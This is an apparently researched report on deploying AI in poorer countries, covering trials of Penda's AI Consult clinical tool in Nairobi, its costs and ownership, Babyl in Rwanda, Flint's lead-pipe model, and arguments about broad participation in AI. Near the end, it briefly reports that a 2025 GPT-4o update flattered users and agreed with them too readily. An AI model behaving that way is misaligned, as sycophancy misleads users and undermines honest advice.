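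OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5 without knowing which officers had the tool, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the seven weeks after an initial month in which officers got used to the tool. The error rates were calculated from the reductions and from Korom and colleagues' estimates of how many errors the tool would prevent in 400,000 visits.

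| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The reductions are worthwhile, but by this standard half of the visits still contained a treatment error. Even when the tool's final treatment rating was green, the physicians found an error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red.

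The physicians often disagreed. Pairs who judged the same visit scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement probably hid some of the tool's benefit, because random mistakes by judges who don't know which group a visit came from tend to make the groups look more alike.

A bigger worry is that the physicians judged only the written records. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490. An officer who had always asked about allergies but only now recorded the answer would seem to have made fewer errors. This probably explains some of the improvement in history-taking, which was the largest in the table. It explains less of the improvement in prescribing, since the record shows which medicines the officer ordered.

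Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits. Of those treated by officers with the tool, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by officers without it (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. Patients given medicines that the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicines they wanted.

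OpenAI paid for the study, and seven of its staff are co-authors. The blind ratings are a good safeguard, but people with less at stake needed to test the result.

### Getting clinicians to heed the warnings

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place. For comparison, it also ran the tool silently for the officers without access, recording the warnings they would have seen. In the first weeks the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the officers who could see the warnings were mostly not acting on them.

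When many officers used the tool at once, its answers came too late to be useful, so Penda rewrote the code to speed them up. Some officers also typed their notes after the patient had collected the medicines. Penda coached them to type during the visit.

From March, Penda also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to demonstrate the tool and coach the others. Penda told each officer how many visits they had left in red and how they ranked among their peers, which surprised many of them. By the end of the study, officers with the tool left about 20% of visits in red, compared with about 40% for officers without it.

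The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could easily have been chance, and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for the improvement, but the faster software arrived at about the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. Both figures are also uncertain enough that the true difference between them may be small. Coaching didn't reach everyone, and the officers who ignored the most warnings were ignoring more of them by the end.

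Heeding the warnings took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool compared with 13.0 without it. Officers also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group.

Penda reviewed the cases of two patients who died. One was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer had the tool. The model raised several red warnings, but warnings did not appear reliably early in the study, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer was in the comparison group, so the red warnings were hidden. Any trial that withholds a tool takes this risk, though trials rarely have a record of the advice they withheld.

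### The larger trial, published in 2026

The best evidence comes from *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team came from a Kenyan research programme and the University of Birmingham, and the Gates Foundation funded the work. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial.

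The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned hospital care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged which cases were failures without knowing which officers had the tool. Phone calls reached about 99% of patients, so this was a much better measure of health than the one in the 2025 study.

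Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (p = 0.13).

The tool's group did slightly worse before the adjustment and better after it because the two groups of officers were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw an officer without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose that treatment normally fails for 1% of patients at clinic A and 4% at clinic B, and the tool cuts both rates by a quarter. If 70% of the tool's patients go to clinic B and 70% of the other patients go to clinic A, treatment will fail for 2.3% of patients with the tool and 1.9% without it. The adjustment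 is therefore reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends entirely on it.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, which now looks unlikely, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that estimate is right, Penda would have about 2,000 fewer failures a year. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

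In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 70% higher odds of writing an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. But the tool made no clear difference to the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

Together, the two studies suggest why better plans did so little for patients. The physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the officer does, so most of the errors the tool prevents would not have hurt anyone within two weeks. Some errors could matter later, such as a missed case of high blood pressure, but high blood pressure is one of the diagnoses that did not become more common.

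Two features of the trial may have hidden some of the benefit. Penda added no new incentives to use the tool during the trial, and of the 1,000 red warnings that the family physicians reviewed, officers fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%. The trial also began at the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended. If the researchers reassigned the officers, about half of the comparison group had probably just spent eleven weeks using the tool and may have kept habits they learned from it.

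The tool seems reasonably safe. The physicians rated 92% of the red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. None of the 33 deaths and hospital stays during the trial was linked to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The trial provides good evidence at level 3 of the four levels of evaluation, because officers' recorded decisions improved, but no clear evidence at level 4. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), the announcement from one of the research centres involved, gives much the same summary.

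### Use and cost since the trial

The tool was still in use in 2026, well after the trial. Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri credited it with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant a few months earlier. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. This is only one account, and Penda doesn't seem to have said publicly whether all 16 clinics now use the tool.

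The model costs about four US cents per patient, or $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits. In the trial, patients whose officers had the tool spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, so Agweyu and colleagues suggest it could pay for itself. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance. The savings also probably go to patients and insurers, while Penda pays for the model and sells the medicines through its own pharmacies.

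Staff time could cost far more. If every visit took 3.4 minutes longer, as in the 2025 study, Penda would need nearly 23,000 extra hours a year, roughly the work of eleven full-time officers. The trial was more encouraging, with a median visit of 11 minutes in both groups. Neither study includes the cost of the coaches or engineers.

### When the model changes

Both studies used GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released stronger models before the first study came out in July 2025. The trial enrolled its last patient that month, and its results appeared eleven months later. Agweyu and colleagues describe these results as a benchmark for one point in time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

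An AI model tested in a trial may no longer be on sale when the results appear. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) examined 741 registered trials involving AI and found that they were due to last 11.3 months on average, long enough for the leading companies to release more than three generations of models. The comparison group can also change during a trial, as people start to use AI on their own. The officers in Penda's comparison group kept their usual sources of information, which could have included a chatbot on their phones.

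The studies' findings about timing, pop-ups and coaching will probably stay useful for longer than the measured effect of GPT-4o, because a better model can't do much about advice that people don't take. At Penda, physicians approved of 92% of the red warnings, but officers fully followed only a fifth of them. A newer model could help most by catching the errors that GPT-4o missed and marked with a green tick.

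Penda can replace the model easily because its own knowledge is in the written instructions, whereas Insecurity Insight has to retrain its classifier on newly labelled articles. But Penda adjusted the instructions until GPT-4o gave a tolerable number of red warnings, and a different model could give more with the same instructions. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, so a more capable model that took half a minute to answer might do worse in practice.

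Penda could test a new model by running it silently on real visits, as it did in 2025. It couldn't rely on the share of visits left in red, because the model itself decides what is red, and a stricter model would leave more visits in red even if the officers' care were the same. AI grading has a similar weakness. Two other OpenAI models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, but they put the reduction in treatment errors at 19% and 22%, compared with the physicians' 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers may have learned to write notes that suit a language model. Having physicians judge a sample of visits would take longer but be more reliable.

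Penda seems able to change the model behind AI Consult without a regulator's approval. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that the tool was outside its remit. That makes it easy to move to a better model, but leaves Penda to judge whether the new one is safe. Penda doesn't seem to have said which model the tool uses now.

### How other organisations deal with the same problem

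One answer is to run faster trials. The Center for Global Development cites an eight-week trial of an AI maths tutor with more than 1,700 pupils in Sierra Leone, which found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations. The think tank also suggests adding a third group that gets a cheaper model, or whatever version a government could afford to run. For Penda, a third group could have received the warnings without the coaching, which would have shown how much the software alone would help another clinic. The think tank also wants a public register of pilots that never went further.

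Another answer is to test small changes constantly and save the full trial for later. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, written with the head of the charity Digital Green, describes the charity's use of this approach with FarmerChat, which gives farming advice to about 1.6 million people in six countries. Further training on one set of crop questions raised the share of correct information in the answers from 26% to above 50%. Removing a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21%. In a survey in Kenya, about seven in ten users said they had acted on the advice. Randomised trials are now under way.

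This suits a product that changes every month, but each step relies on a proxy for the real goal. IDinsight accepts such proxies between full evaluations. Penda's results are a reason for caution, because the tool improved nearly every measure of what officers wrote without clearly improving patients' health.

In December 2026 the Center for Global Development published case studies of five organisations, which it announced in *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*. Organisations that used the center's evaluation playbook had asked to see how others applied it.

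### Who owns which part

| Part | Owner | What Penda could do without the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics, staff and the decision to use the tool | Penda | Not applicable |
| Instructions to the model | Penda, which has published them | Not applicable |
| Patient record software | EasyClinic, a software company | Move to another system, at considerable cost |
| Language model | OpenAI | Switch to another company's model |

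Penda therefore meets most of the definition of local ownership. It controls the budget, decides how the tool behaves and can turn it off. OpenAI also describes Penda as the tool's builder and itself as a partner in the study.

The project is vulnerable because Penda can use its model only on OpenAI's terms, whereas Jacaranda runs its own downloaded copy. OpenAI could raise the price of GPT-4o or retire it, and Penda would have to pay more or switch models. At four cents a patient this is a small risk, as long as several companies sell similar models. The record software is probably harder to replace, because EasyClinic built the triggers and warnings into it.

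### Other African clinics

Other organisations can already copy parts of the tool. The instructions are free, and Penda and EasyClinic offer a demonstration copy for three years, with a $700 set-up fee and hosting fees of up to $500 a month. Anyone who wants to use the whole system with patients has to negotiate a price. In a personal newsletter, Fairless writes that new programmes are offering money and computing credits for clinical tools like this, and argues that such narrow uses don't address the larger changes that AI will bring to poorer countries.

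It is unclear whether the tool would work elsewhere. *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026) cites the differing results of two studies of the Kenyan tool as a reason for caution. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might gain more than Penda, because Penda already audits its officers and gives them feedback, which leaves fewer mistakes for the tool to catch.

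Those clinics would also lack much of what made the tool usable at Penda, which had eight years' experience with electronic records, engineers who could fix slow warnings within weeks, and managers who could see which officers ignored the warnings. A clinic with paper records couldn't run the tool, and a public clinic with one officer and a long queue might not have an extra three minutes per patient. Nobody seems to have published a trial of AI Consult outside Penda's clinics.

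## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases at the latest date for which evidence exists.

| Case | Who paid | Who runs it | Latest known status | Strongest evidence of impact | Who could keep it going alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer leaders, Los Angeles | The research team | Nobody now | Not in use, 2026 | Less unprotected sex reported than with no programme (not randomised) | Nobody |
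| SAHELI, India | ARMMAN, with free work from Google's researchers | ARMMAN | Project ended, summer 2025 | More women kept listening | Probably ARMMAN |
| News classifier, Insecurity Insight | Dataminr built it; grants pay the staff | Insecurity Insight | Probably in use, May 2026 | None beyond finding more relevant articles | Insecurity Insight, though retraining may be hard |
| Phone model, Togo | GiveDirectly paid the cash | University researchers ran the model | Payments based on it ended, August 2021 | Randomised trial of the cash: small gains in food security and mental health | Nobody |
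| Flood forecasts | Google | Google | Running, August 2026 | Early trial results: volunteers brought more warnings in time | Google |
| PROMPTS, Kenya | Mostly foreign donors | Jacaranda Health | Running, November 2026 | Randomised trial of the whole service: small changes in behaviour | Nobody, without donors |
| AI Consult, Nairobi | Penda, with OpenAI credits | Penda | In use, 2026 | Randomised trial: better treatment plans, no clear gain in health | Penda, if some company sells a suitable model |

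Four of the seven systems are still running and three have stopped. Comparing them is more useful for working out why some lasted than for estimating how often projects last, because only well-documented projects were eligible as cases.

### Staff, money and accuracy

The systems that lasted are not the most accurate ones. Insecurity Insight's classifier misses many relevant articles and Google's river model misses many floods, but both are still running. Togo's phone model is not in use, although it beat every other method the government could have used in rural areas in 2020. The Los Angeles algorithm, which needed only a dozen interviews and a laptop, is not in use either.

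Each of the four surviving projects belongs to an organisation that employs people to run the system or do the work it supports. Staff seem to matter more than a secure budget. Google and Penda can pay for their systems from their own income. Insecurity Insight and Jacaranda depend on grants that they have to keep renewing, yet their systems have also lasted.

SAHELI fits this pattern poorly. ARMMAN had the callers, the data and a service more than ten years old, but the system still stopped because a larger government service took over from mMitra. Togo's government still pays poor households but now chooses them by survey. In both places the work continued with a different tool. In Los Angeles the work stopped because nobody paid for peer-leader training once the researchers left.

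Money and staff seem to decide whether the work continues, while accuracy helps decide which tool people use for it. In simulations, the survey-based test that Togo now uses found more of the poorest people than the phone model did. A centre that can't afford to train peer leaders has no use for even the best algorithm for choosing them, whereas a mediocre tool can last for years if it helps paid staff.

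### Measured results and survival

Togo has the clearest trial evidence that people's welfare improved, but the trial tested the cash and not the phone model, which is no longer used. Los Angeles has moderate evidence of safer behaviour, but nobody uses the algorithm. Insecurity Insight's classifier is probably still running, although nobody has shown that it changed any aid agency's decisions.

One reason is that a research grant often pays for both the trial and the system, so the two end together. In Los Angeles and Togo, the team that measured the effects also ran the algorithm. Organisations that run a service year after year have less reason to pay for a trial, and often can't wait for one. PROMPTS, for example, was in wide use years before the results of its main trial came out.

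PROMPTS is harder to interpret because it has a good trial and has kept growing. The trial may have helped Jacaranda raise money, but donors had backed the service long before the results came out. Penda also kept using AI Consult before anyone had published results on whether patients were better off.

Governments also spend heavily without evidence of benefit. *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach*, from Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that Peru spent $180 million on laptops for primary schools, and that an evaluation found no effect on learning, or a negative one. Projects can both have evidence and survive, as the Brazilian essay platform Letrus did when Espírito Santo extended it to all its schools after a trial. None of the seven cases followed that order of trial first, then expansion.

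### What local ownership adds

Local owners have been good at adapting their systems. Jacaranda has replaced its AI several times, and Penda rewrote its warnings until officers could work with them. Lin and colleagues describe an organisation that insisted on training for its own staff while a university built it a chatbot for farmers, so it could run the chatbot after the university left.

But trained staff need salaries, and Jacaranda still relies on donors for most of its costs. Hosting can be a burden too. Fadoyin's *Pilot Purgatory*, an opinion piece about African AI, points out that start-ups pay for cloud computing in dollars while their own currencies fluctuate.

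Google's flood forecasts have spread further than the other six systems because a rich company pays for them, though no country that uses them owns any part of the service. They are the strongest counterexample to the idea that local ownership keeps systems running. Local ownership has more effect on who decides when a system ends. ARMMAN wound down mMitra for its own reasons, whereas Bangladesh's forecasting centre would have no say if Google closed Flood Hub.

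Building a system with a public body that already has staff and a budget may combine the advantages. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that Uganda's communications regulator has made the organisation's method of analysing consumer complaints part of its regular reports. The organisation is describing its own work, but neither Togo's phone model nor the Los Angeles algorithm had this kind of handover.

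### What researchers and partner organisations blame

Majumdar and colleagues asked 26 researchers what stops projects from being used, and Lin and colleagues interviewed 16 people from partner organisations. Both the researchers and the partners complained about short grants that don't cover maintenance.

The researchers also blamed the way universities reward them. A doctoral student can spend months on engineering for a partner while classmates publish three papers a year. One researcher had added technical refinements of little practical use so that reviewers would accept work from the field, and one of the paper's own authors had included trivial theorems for similar reasons. Few labs want to maintain a system once the paper is out. Some couldn't, because students graduate and the software engineering for a complex system can cost millions of dollars.

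Partners change too. Charities that rely on volunteers lose the people researchers have trained. One company turned to generative AI after ChatGPT came out and neglected its joint project. A hospital contact kept one team waiting for a year and a half. The team then found another hospital and applied for a grant with it within three months.

Sometimes the people who were supposed to use the tool never wanted it, like the rangers who asked for better shoes. In a project on forecasting locust swarms, an official protective of their own expertise doubted the model's value, and the work went no further than a proof of concept. But Majumdar and colleagues list a system for forecasting locusts and irrigation needs as deployed. The shelved work may have been only one part of that system.

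The partner organisations put more of the blame on funders and researchers. One interviewee had worked on a data platform that contained everything the funder wanted to see, but warned that it might be in a form nobody in the field wanted. A project to track bees in Indian cities had funding for only one year, which was too short to produce a workable model. Another interviewee said that university labs stop working on a project once they finish the paper.

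Only two of Lin and colleagues' 14 projects reached deployment, and the partner organisation had started both. This is weak evidence that projects do better when the partner starts them, because partners had started seven of the 14, and two projects picked at random would both be among those seven about 23% of the time. One of the deployed projects used a simple linear regression because the organisation preferred it to an advanced tool that only highly trained analysts could support.

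The agreement about short grants is fairly convincing, because the two groups have different interests. But the interviews can't show how much each cause matters, since projects that lasted faced many of the same problems. TRIM-AI came from a university lab, with the usual pressure to publish, and went into daily use because Jacaranda had engineers and helpdesk staff to run it. Penda's officers mostly ignored the software's warnings at first, so Penda made the software faster and coached the officers. A visiting research team could have made the software faster, but it would have had no authority to tell officers how they ranked among their colleagues.

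### Buying AI, or accepting it as a gift

Aid agencies' purchasing rules also cause problems. *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, draws on 70 interviews. Coppi argues that agencies buy software largely on price, as if it were a fixed asset, although the supplier can change it after the sale. AI often enters an agency through updates and add-ons to software it already has, without anyone deciding to buy it.

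Vota (2026), in *Our Current Procurement Systems Buy Trucks, Not AI Software*, cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy on one mathematical task fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. An agency can take that long to buy a model, so it might sign a contract for one that no longer behaves as it did in testing. Vota's example of a service exposed to this risk is aprendIA, a chatbot for teachers that the International Rescue Committee built on OpenAI's models.

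Much of the AI in aid work never goes through purchasing. In a 2025 survey that Vota cites, 93% of humanitarian workers had tried AI tools, but only 8% of their organisations had integrated AI widely. Two of Lin and colleagues' interviewees also said that legal complications had kept their organisations from buying and deploying products as planned.

None of the seven cases seems to have begun with a competitive tender, and several began as gifts from a technology company or a university team. A gift spares the partner a slow purchasing process, but it usually comes with no contract requiring anyone to repair the system and no money in the next year's budget to pay for repairs.

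Coppi thinks the safest course is for aid organisations to lead development themselves, with open-source software and suppliers they trust, but accepts that most can't afford this soon. Insecurity Insight and Jacaranda come close, since both run downloaded models themselves, but technology companies helped them do so. Shared services could make it cheaper for others. The UN's computing centre now offers UN agencies several ways to host AI and a place to test it safely.

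### The 2025 aid cuts

The US government closed USAID in 2025, and other governments cut their aid budgets. *New Humanitarian Actors* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, puts the US commitments that ended in the billions of dollars. It estimates one million deaths in 2025 among people who lost access to food, clean water and health care. Nobody seems to have counted the AI projects that closed because of these cuts.

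The direct damage to the seven cases looks limited, mainly because few of them depended on USAID. Insecurity Insight, which did have a USAID grant, was still publishing in the summer of 2026. But this is weak evidence about other projects, because one that lost its funding in early 2025 would probably have left too few documents to become a case.

The indirect damage is probably larger. Most of these systems help staff decide whom to phone, treat or pay, so they are of little use once the staff have gone. USAID also ran Development Innovation Ventures, which funded the stage after the pilot. Coppi reports that the number of organisations building AI in poorer countries is growing rapidly and warns that the fall in funding may leave them more dependent on large technology companies. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic describes governments investing in for-profit companies to fill the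 funding gap.

### Babyl in Rwanda

Rwanda had already relied on a company for part of its health service. The patterns above do not draw on its experience or that of Flint, Michigan, so these two cases provide a small test of them.

Babyl offered Rwandans medical consultations by phone. Its parent company, Babylon Health, started the service in 2016 and later signed a ten-year agreement with the government. According to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy*, Babyl had 2.8 million users at the end of 2022, about a fifth of the population, and reportedly provided 4,000 consultations a day. Babylon announced an AI tool to sort patients by urgency only after the service had registered more than 2.6 million patients.

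The care seems to have been good. *The Medium Matters* compared in-person and phone care across 2,532 appointments with people posing as patients. Phone care was better for respiratory infections and equally good for malaria. ICTworks, a blog on technology in development, identifies the phone service as Babyl's. The study measured the clinicians' decisions, so it does not show that the AI tool worked or that patients recovered faster.

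In August 2023 a deal to rescue Babylon collapsed, a customer that had provided almost half of its US business cancelled nearly all its contracts, and Babylon went bankrupt. It had made an operating loss of $369.8 million in 2022. A former employee told allAfrica that Babyl stopped operating around 7 September.

*Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026) explains the closure differently. The researchers spoke to 192 patients, health workers and others, and concluded that many problems contributed, including dependence on donors and poor links with public clinics. Clinic staff couldn't see Babyl's records, and the medicines it prescribed were often out of stock. Every participant over 50 needed an agent's help to use the service, but five of the 12 health centres had no agent.

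But the interviews ended in January 2023, months before the closure, and the number of users had kept growing despite these problems. The bankruptcy explains the timing much better. Donors were probably not the main source of money. The Gates Foundation's $2.2 million was tiny compared with Babylon's losses, though the company's totals don't show how much it spent in Rwanda.

Babyl fits the patterns well. It had satisfied users, good care and a presence at 450 of Rwanda's 510 primary health facilities, but it still closed when its parent company, Babylon, ran out of money. No Rwandan organisation could keep it running. Closer links with the clinics might not have saved the company, but they could have made the service easier for the government to continue. Google is far richer than Babylon was, so bankruptcy is unlikely to end its flood forecasts, but the countries that use them have no more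 control over the service than Rwanda had over Babyl.

### Flint's lead pipes

In 2014 Flint changed its water supply, and the new water drew lead out of old pipes. The city then had to replace the lead and galvanised-steel pipes that connect homes to the mains, but its records were wrong almost half the time. Bridge Michigan's *How U-M data nerds helped Flint find homes dangerous lead pipes* describes how researchers used a $150,000 grant from Google to build a model of the risk at each home. The home's age, value and location were the most useful information, and what each dig found improved the next predictions.

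At the end of 2017 Flint signed a $5 million contract with the engineering firm AECOM, which set the model aside. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) describes a bad handover. The previous manager's contract had ended in October, and AECOM's was not signed until 28 December. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, then emailed AECOM's manager five times and got no reply. The manager said AECOM had only a map, while Schwartz said his team had offered a score for every address. The mayor also wanted digging in every ward and at every house on the chosen blocks, because residents complained when crews skipped their homes.

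The table shows how the share of digs that found a hazardous pipe changed. The counts come from BlueConduit's *MLive* (2019). The costs use a formula from *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020), in which contractors receive $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that finds nothing to replace.

| Year | Homes checked | Hazardous pipes found | Share | Cost per pipe replaced |
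|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, with the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% | about $6,300 |
| 2018, without it | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% | about $22,200 |
| 2019 (part), model back from spring | 3,863 | 1,413 | 36.6% | about $10,200 |

In 2018 crews made 5.7 fruitless digs for every pipe they replaced, which would add about $17,200 to the basic $5,000 cost of each replacement. This estimate is too high, because for part of the year AECOM exposed pipes with water jets, at $300 or less each time.

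Some of the decline in 2018 would have happened anyway, since the earlier crews had worked where lead was most common. But crews could still have found plenty of lead. The five voting precincts where the model predicted the most hazardous pipes had 74 digs in 2018, while the five that AECOM dug most had 1,565. In the Fifth Ward, 156 of 163 digs found lead. Schwartz later co-founded BlueConduit, the company that sells the method, so he and his colleagues have an interest in the comparison. The counts come from records that a lawsuit forced Flint to publish.

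That lawsuit also brought the model back. The environmental group NRDC, which had sued the city over its pipes, argued that Flint was digging in the wrong places, and the state said it would suspend payments. According to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, a February 2019 amendment to the settlement required a more efficient method. BlueConduit reports a rise from 15% to 64% as the result, but the 64% covers only homes on the model's priority list. At the other homes where the city dug, the share was 3%. The overall share for 2019 was about 37%, partly because some of the digs came before the model's return.

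Flint's model was free and accurate, but the city still dropped it when the contractor changed, which fits the pattern in the other seven cases. Accuracy mattered more in Flint than in most of them, because NRDC and the state had a reason to intervene when the share of useful digs fell. None of the other seven had an outsider with both the data to notice such a mistake and the legal power to correct it.

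Flint is also evidence against the idea that local ownership is enough. The city controlled the budget and the decision, and its elected mayor chose a policy that many residents wanted. That policy left some residents' lead pipes in the ground longer.

The residents who wanted certainty eventually got it. Flint finished the required replacements in June 2025, after checking 28,000 pipes and replacing nearly 11,000, according to NRDC. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that crews inspected the city's last service line on 31 July 2026. Since the city checked nearly every pipe, the model's main benefit was probably to get the lead out sooner, not to avoid digging. The method has outlasted the project, and more than 50 US cities now use BlueConduit's methods, according to the City of Detroit's announcement *Detroit's lead service line replacement program to use cost-efficient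 location technology*.

### When ending is not failure

A project that ended did not necessarily fail. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) argues that a decision not to deploy a system can show responsible restraint, and that conferences and journals should reward researchers who document failures. Some of Lin and colleagues' interviewees also valued projects that their organisations never put to use. One government agency worked with students for a summer on ranking environmental complaints and understood its own problem better as a result. This benefit sounds real, though people who have spent months on a project have reason to look for something good in it.

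A fair test of how a project ended is whether the people in charge chose to stop, and whether the people they served then had something at least as good. By this test, Flint's programme ended successfully, because no known lead pipes were left in use. TRIM-AI probably passes too, since a newer model has replaced it.

Togo mostly passes because the government now has survey data that identify poor households better than phone records did, and its payment system outlasted the phone model. But the rural payments ended in 2021 and nationwide payments began only in December 2025, so many poor families probably waited years for the better method.

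SAHELI is a less clear case. ARMMAN chose to move on, and the government's service reaches far more women than mMitra did, but no health workers phone the women who stop listening to it. The loss is probably small, because the evidence that the calls changed women's health habits was weak.

The Los Angeles project fails the test. Shi and colleagues named it among the field's successes in 2020, alongside the work on Flint's pipes, but the centres lost a programme that they seem to have wanted to keep. The trial may have shown that no AI was needed, because by one measure risky sex had fallen just as much after three months when leaders were chosen for their popularity. That would be a useful finding, but it supports running a peer-leader programme without the algorithm, and there is no sign that the centres have one. Babyl also fails, since its users and the Rwandan government lost it because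 of a bankruptcy abroad.

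## Does broad participation steer advanced AI toward beneficial ends?

People who say that broad participation steers advanced AI toward beneficial ends mean at least four different things, and what happens to a flood forecasting project or a helpline after the pilot ends is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

### Four versions of the claim

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, argues that wide use of AI leads developers to correct it. He favors iterative deployment, which means releasing a product early, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), an interview about his book *Superagency*, he says cars improved this way. In AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future* (2025), he says developers are steered by whether people engage with a product and by what users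 and the press say about it. Hoffman has a stake in this argument, since at the time he sat on Microsoft's board and had invested early in OpenAI.

A second version is that AI becomes more beneficial when more people build it for social needs. This hope drives much of the AI for social good movement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, holds a broader form of it. FLI wants people from different professions, communities and regions to shape the future of technology together, according to *Futures*, its description of one of its programmes. The programme gives grants, commissions stories about good futures and works with religious groups. FLI then uses the results to identify the policies and institutions that would be needed, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026).

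Others want the public to help decide how models behave. The Collective Intelligence Project, which Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded in 2023, organises "alignment assemblies" in which members of the public discuss what they want from AI. Andresen (2023), in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, describes its partnership with OpenAI, whose Democratic Inputs to AI grants also funded experiments in democratic decision-making.

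The most demanding version of this claim is that AI will serve most people only if they share the power to make decisions about it. *Democratising AI*, by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, separates four things that companies mean by the term: wider use, development, profit-sharing and governance. It argues that wider access is not good in itself, because the public might prefer to restrict some systems, and that governance should therefore come first. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw a similar conclusion from history in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that the gains from new technology have been widely shared only when workers and voters had enough power to influence how employers used it.

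These camps overlap. Siddarth, one of Seger's co-authors, writes in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* that wider use and development will achieve very little unless the public also shares in the benefits and the decisions.

### The argument as premises

The version about building for social needs can be written as an argument with five premises:

1. People outside the leading companies can start AI projects.
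2. The projects last.
3. The projects help people.
4. What people learn from the projects reaches the developers of advanced AI.
5. Those developers then change what they build or how they release it.

Outsiders can certainly start projects. Many of these probably don't last, and where they have helped people, the measured gains are small.

Broad participation could steer advanced AI even if few projects last, because a handful of influential ones might be enough. Suppose that outsiders start 1,000 projects, a third of them last, and half of those help people, which leaves about 170. If one in 50 of these taught a leading company something that changed its models, there would be about three such cases, and they might matter more than all the others combined. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether such cases exist. Project records provide almost no evidence on this, because evaluators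 follow the people a project serves and not the engineers at the company that supplied the model.

The other versions of the claim depend on fewer assumptions. Hoffman's version doesn't depend on any charity keeping a system running, because ordinary users supply the lessons, and a developer could learn as much from a failed project as from a successful one. The versions based on public input and shared power don't involve these projects at all, so neither the end of the Los Angeles programme nor the growth of PROMPTS is evidence for or against them.

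All four versions also assume that when participation changes a model, the model improves, which isn't guaranteed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then powering ChatGPT, because the update made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Hoffman could fairly cite the quick reversal after public complaints as an example of iterative deployment working. But feedback from many users had also helped cause the problem, because people tend to reward answers that please them.

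### Whether lessons reach the developers

Staff from companies that train leading models worked on at least four of the seven projects and could have carried lessons back. Google staff worked on SAHELI, PROMPTS and the flood forecasts, and OpenAI staff worked on AI Consult. AI Consult is the most likely source of such lessons, since OpenAI paid for doctors to judge how well clinicians did with its own general-purpose model. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have said that it changed a later model as a result. Google's researchers mostly worked on small, specialised models, and what they learned about call times in Mumbai probably has little use in a chatbot.

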